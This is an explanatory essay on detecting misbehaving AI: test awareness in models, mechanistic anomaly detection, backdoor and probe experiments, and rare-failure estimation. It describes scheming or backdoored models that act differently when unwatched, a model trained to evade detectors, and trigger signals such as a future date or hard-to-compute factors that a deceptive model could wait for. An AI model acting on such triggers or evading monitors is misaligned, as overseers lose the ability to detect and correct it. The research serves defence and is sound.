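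The available figures suggest that current models are not perfectly invariant to whether they are being tested. Anthropic analysed the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 and connected awareness of the test with a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour is, or whether it makes the model look safer or less safe than it is.

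These uncertainties also affect the overall claim in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. (A model is *misaligned* if it acts against its developers' intentions.) The report treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that depends on context. Ordinary tests are more likely to reveal pervasive misalignment, because it should appear in test cases too. Anthropic lists two limitations, among others: awareness of tests may be more common than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

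METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

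An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited depends less on whether tests resemble deployment. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it can't do so in any context, whether or not it recognises a test. The argument still assumes that the model performed as well as it could when testers measured its capabilities, and it has to be made again for each more capable model.

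## Detecting misbehaviour by a change in mechanism

A model that passes its tests can still misbehave in use. Developers can run exchangeability tests after release, but these examine only the inputs or the errors. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* examines how the network produces each output. It flags inputs on which the network's behaviour arises for a different reason than on trusted data, meaning cases where people are confident that nothing is wrong.

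### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In his example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show over the next hour. If it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, the owner wants to know whether the diamond really will be safe or someone will tamper with the cameras.

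The owner starts with trusted cases in which the diamond appeared safe and really was. Researchers then use the network's weights and the properties of its inputs to explain why it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal explanation doesn't apply. Christiano argues that it wouldn't apply even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

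Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. A pigeon in the vault would be unusual, but the diamond would still appear safe for the normal reason. If the diamond were swapped between two frames, the footage would look ordinary.

ARC's draft procedure allows for several normal reasons and for a few bad cases among the trusted ones. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in 99 per cent of the trusted cases, a guard stopped a thief in 0.95 per cent, and someone tampered with the cameras unnoticed in 0.05 per cent. The owner doesn't know which reasons are bad, only that they account for less than 0.1 per cent of these cases. The procedure raises an alarm if any set of reasons that accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of the trusted cases fails to account for the new case.

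One such set omits tampering, so new tampering triggers the alarm. None omits the guard, but if the guard had stopped thieves in only 0.05 per cent of the trusted cases, some sets would omit it, and a successful defence would trigger the alarm too.

ARC acknowledges this problem and suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a guard saves the diamond, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there. A robber has to fake each reading separately. The procedure could require the normal explanation to account for the agreement between the sensors, regardless of how the diamond was kept safe. ARC put this idea mostly on hold until it had a better account of what an explanation is.

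### When the normal explanation relies on a symmetry

Zhang and colleagues' regression layer, which replaces a matrix inverse with a stored constant, shows how much a detector's result depends on the wording of the explanation. An explanation of the layer's accuracy might require rotationally invariant inputs, or it might require only that S, the average of xxᵀ over the prompt, is close to the identity, which is the weaker property the layer uses. The table shows what a detector based on each explanation would do on long prompts.

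| Prompt | Layer's answer | Check for rotational invariance | Check that S is near the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs of +1s and −1s | Right | Alarm | No alarm |
| Every Gaussian input doubled | Four times too large | No alarm | Alarm |
| Inputs stretched along one axis | Usually wrong | Alarm | Alarm |
| Stretched inputs, but the query's errors cancel | Right | Alarm | Alarm |

The first check raises a false alarm on a harmless input that lacks the symmetry and misses a harmful input that has it. The second check avoids both mistakes. Its alarm in the last row is arguably justified, since the layer's output there is correct only by coincidence.

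Checking S is also practical. With 20-dimensional inputs and 100 examples, the average squared coordinate is 1 in training, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between prompts. Multiplying the inputs by 2 raises it to 4. A mild stretch is harder to detect because S already varies considerably between directions in prompts of this length.

The check can take as much computation as the network skipped. The 20-bit count, for example, works because the first 20 bits of a shuffled list are a random sample of all 100. If a shuffled list happens to start with 20 ones, this explanation still applies in full, but the estimate is wrong. To catch that list, a detector would have to compare the first 20 bits with the rest, which means counting all 100 bits, and that count gives the right answer without the network.

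### An unchanged mechanism with a wrong answer

The regression layer outputs 4.25 instead of 2 on a prompt with inputs at (±2, ±0.5), hidden weights (1, 1) and the query (1, 1). It does the same multiplications as on any other prompt. Whether this counts as a mechanistic anomaly depends on what "mechanism" and "behaviour" mean.

If a mechanism is only the computation inside the network, nothing anomalous has happened. A detector would then look only for new computations, such as a response to a hidden trigger, and developers would need a separate test of the inputs to catch the error. But this definition fits poorly with ARC's examples. A network that predicts the camera footage by simulating the vault might use the same simulation whether the diamond is undisturbed or stolen. ARC also hopes to detect a model that turns deceptive even if its honest and deceptive answers involve the same parts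 of the network.

A mechanism can also include the conditions under which it works. ARC asks for an explanation in terms of the weights and the input distribution, so the explanation of the layer's accuracy includes the condition that S is close to the identity. That condition is false for this prompt, so the detector should flag the prompt. Including such conditions causes more false alarms, because a broken condition doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

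Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers specify which behaviour they want to explain. The same formula explains why the layer outputs 4.25 here and 2 on a square prompt, but it explains a *correct* answer only on the square prompt. People who use the network care about correct answers, so the second definition seems more useful. A detector could still report which kind of change it found, since a new computation may call for investigation and a broken condition for retraining.

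A detector also needs access to the part of the network where the condition is visible. The layer's summary of the examples, the average of yx, is (4, 0.25) on this prompt. A square prompt with hidden weights (4, 0.25) has the same summary, but 4.25 is the right answer for that prompt. A detector that reads only the summary can't tell the two prompts apart, but one that also reads the inputs or the attention scores can.

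### Quirky language models

The best-known experiments on language models come from the research group EleutherAI, which trained "quirky" models. A quirky model answers as accurately as it can when the prompt mentions Alice, but uses an unreliable rule, which is sometimes right, when the prompt mentions Bob. The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions, then has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

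EleutherAI scores detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance. In the first experiments, in 2023, the average was 0.95. But the detector could succeed just by noticing a name other than Alice, so the researchers created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used others. With these names, the best detector that judged each prompt as it arrived averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B. The best detector with access to all the unlabelled test prompts at once averaged 0.94.

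Results were much worse with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, on questions other than arithmetic. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and stopped prioritising the work. The table shows figures from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), averaged over many detectors.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
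| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned the difference between Alice and Bob in all four cases, so there was a difference to detect even on the two kinds of question where the detectors did no better than chance. EleutherAI found that detection worked well when the network's activity in Alice's contexts was far from its activity in Bob's, and that the two were closer together in Llama.

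These experiments changed the names and the difficulty of the questions. In two datasets, the balance of answers also flipped by accident, from nearly all "true" in the trusted data to nearly all "false" in the test. On Mistral, detectors still averaged 0.91 on the dataset of questions about cities, but only 0.52 on the dataset of science questions. None of the changes removed a symmetry that researchers knew the network's mechanism depended on. The new names come closest, since swapping one Alice-like name for another leaves the right answer unchanged.

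The simplest detector measures the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far a network's activity is from its average on trusted data, relative to its spread in each direction on that data. If the spread is 1 along one axis and 0.1 along another, moving by 1 counts as a distance of 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. When a symmetry keeps some quantity in the network nearly constant on trusted data, its spread is close to zero, so even a small change in it gets a high score, whether or not the change is harmful.

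Harmless changes shifted the activity in EleutherAI's experiments. In a middle layer of Mistral, Bob's questions about cities separated from Alice's along one direction, while Alice's hard questions separated from her easy ones along another. EleutherAI suggests the second direction may track the size of the city. Mahalanobis distance combines both shifts into a single number.

### Tracing behaviour through the weights

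Attackers can train a model so that its activity looks normal while it misbehaves. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore perturb the weights instead of reading the activity. They make up to 2,000 small perturbations and record how each one changes the loss on trusted examples and on a new input. For the new input, the loss measures how far the perturbed network departs from the original network's answer. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a perturbation that damages it should raise the loss on both. A low correlation between the loss changes on the new input and those on the trusted examples therefore suggests that the new input uses a different mechanism.

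They tested this mainly on *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants by altering some of the training data. Their measure for image classifiers is

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2,

so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. With 5 per cent of the training data altered, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best earlier method averaged 0.83. With 0.1 per cent altered, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers gave each detector the alarm threshold with the best score, which nobody could choose in practice without known examples of the attack.

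The results on language models were stronger. One model produced a hostile message whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. On this model, the new method had an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four activity-based detectors had 0.76. On a model trained to evade detection, the figures were 1.00 and 0.91. The new method took about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion weights, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the older detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector.

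In these tests, the normal inputs came from the same source as the trusted ones, and only the trigger was new. The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but that test did not include the shift from easy to hard questions. In the test closest to a harmless shift, the researchers added noise to the trusted pictures but not to the test pictures. With the strongest noise, one version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while a version that averaged the correlations stayed at about 0.98.

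The same idea could miss a broken assumption when applied to the regression layer. Suppose someone perturbs the layer's stored matrix and compares how its predictions change for two prompts, the second of which is the first with every input doubled, including the query. The second prediction always changes by exactly eight times as much as the first. The correlation between the changes is therefore 1, so the method would not detect the problem, even though the second prediction is four times the correct value.

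Keenan and colleagues also used a measure that penalises differences in size. It would fall to about 0.25 for the doubled prompt. It would fall further, to 0.20, if the labels were ten times larger and the inputs unchanged, even though the layer would be as accurate as before relative to the size of the labels. Any threshold that caught the harmful doubling would therefore also flag the harmless change in the labels.

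### Probes on new kinds of data

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. Developers usually train it on labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, which makes the task easier than anomaly detection but makes the probe depend on the examples they chose.

Results on new kinds of data are mixed at best. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A probe had an AUROC of 0.79 on data like its training data, 0.70 on a new subject, 0.68 on a new model and 0.62 on a new language. The networks were small, with up to 8 billion weights where the number is public, and the only languages were English and Turkish.

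A probe can also ignore information it should need. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audits probes and guard models, which screen text for violations of a rule. Deleting or replacing the rule did not significantly reduce performance in any of 20 subject areas. With the detection rate held at 95 per cent, the false alarm rate rose only from 17.6 to 18.2 per cent. Apparently most violations in these data could be identified from the text alone. A detector that ignores the rule would fail if someone reversed the rule and left the texts unchanged. The detector's probabilities were also less reliable in new subject areas, where the average gap between predicted and actual violation rates rose from 0.023 to 0.156.

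Good average accuracy does not guarantee stable verdicts. Suppose two detectors flag any case with a score above zero. The first gives every bad case a score of 1 and every good case −1, while the second gives them 0.1 and −0.1. Both are perfectly accurate. If a harmless rewording moves a text's score up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, the first detector never changes its verdict, while the second changes its verdict half the time.

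Mohammad and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let m be the distance of a score from the threshold, and let b be the amount by which a harmless change moves it. Then

share of verdicts that change ≥ ½ × P(|m| ≤ b).

If the scores follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the threshold and b is half their standard deviation, at least 19 per cent of verdicts change. Accuracy doesn't determine this figure because it is a poor measure of how many scores lie near the threshold.

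The bound itself assumes a symmetry, namely that harmless changes are equally likely to raise or lower the score, whatever it was before. If translation into Turkish always raised the scores, for example, then no verdict would change if all the scores near the threshold were already above it, and twice as many verdicts would change as the bound requires if they were all below it.

In the experiments, harmless changes altered 25 per cent of the probe's verdicts. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that randomness in training causes over 80 per cent of such instability, but their figures support this for only one of six detectors. For the probe, randomness accounts for 30 per cent of the instability.

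A detector's accuracy can stay the same while many of its verdicts change. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026), which concerns models that read other networks' weights, points out that the change in accuracy is the share of newly right answers minus the share of newly wrong ones. If each share is 10 per cent, accuracy stays the same although at least 20 per cent of the answers have changed. To test a detector under a harmless shift, researchers therefore need to compare its verdicts case by case.

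### Objections to the programme

The forum post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, gives the most detailed criticism. In one example, a robber seizes the diamond using nanobots, which never appeared in the trusted data, and the AI system recovers it with nanobots of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. The former researcher doubts that any definition could count camera tampering as anomalous and this defence as normal. Colleagues at ARC expected false alarms mostly in outlandish cases, while the former researcher expected them whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill.

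ARC suggests another way to distinguish tampering from an honest defence of the diamond. If the AI system carries out only half of the tampering, the camera images tend to be inconsistent, with one showing the diamond and another not. If it carries out only half of an honest defence, the defence might fail, but the images would still be consistent. The critic replies that an honest system may have to protect the cameras from a robber who is tampering with them, and half of that defence would also leave the images inconsistent.

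The critic also objects that a scheming model may betray people for the same reason it behaved well in training. If it always does whatever will bring it the most power, the same calculation could produce both behaviours. As with the regression layer, the mechanism is constant and only the conditions have changed. An explanation could account for this by including the condition that made good behaviour advantageous, such as the model's belief that someone was watching. Researchers would first have to find that condition in the network, and then tolerate false alarms whenever a harmless model noticed that nobody was watching.

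There is also no working algorithm. According to Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, formally defining an anomalous mechanism may be the largest part of the problem. Jenner and his collaborators nevertheless favour experiments, because test problems let them measure progress without a definition. They warn that backdoors differ from scheming, the case that worries them most. A backdoored model is trained to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave for the first time in use, so the strong results on backdoors may not carry over.

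### Estimating rare failures

ARC later put more effort into a related problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask how likely a particular output is on a specified input distribution when it is too rare to appear in random samples. ARC describes this work in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* as a possible way to reduce the worst behaviour of AI systems, including deception.

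In the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton gives distribution shift as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities, because a shift can make a rare failure common. His example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to forge a newspaper that convinces it, but they might write a template with random names and events, so that a few of the many versions would be convincing. Estimating the probability of misbehaviour from the network's internals could then reveal the danger even if no tester produced a convincing version.

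This method suits some mechanisms that depend on a symmetry. For example, anyone who knows how the 20-bit count works can calculate how often it is off by 0.5 on shuffled lists with 50 ones. These errors are so rare that a test on 100,000 such lists would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including one. The method can't help with inputs that the distribution excludes, such as a list with 60 ones when every training list has exactly 50.

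Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs from transformers with one to four layers, run on random tokens. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use roughly as much compute as 100,000 runs. They checked the estimates against about a billion runs. Their best method based on internal activity split the activity just before the output into two parts, then combined parts from different runs as if the two were independent. It beat plain sampling, but *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for the search, did better still. ARC has since turned to simpler networks with random weights, where its estimates beat sampling.

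Other researchers avoid analysing the mechanism. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes measuring failures in altered, failure-prone versions of a model, then extrapolating to the original. According to the post, the trend behind the extrapolation is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

The former ARC researcher is sceptical of this programme too. *Low Probability Estimation* describes a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. As with ARC's detector that combines three rare conditions, the probability of this behaviour depends on whether these properties tend to occur together. That depends on the prompts people write, so it may not be possible to infer from the network's weights.

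A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that no realistic test distribution would contain. One example, which the post credits to Christiano, is the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. Nobody can yet calculate these factors, but the model could check them by multiplying. ARC agrees that its methods would need to become more sophisticated to handle such signals.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. The plan in *Returning to ARC* is to explain a network's behaviour in training, predict from the explanation how it will behave on other inputs, and use those predictions to train it better. For the regression layer, the formula already makes such predictions. For large language models, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance that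 ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
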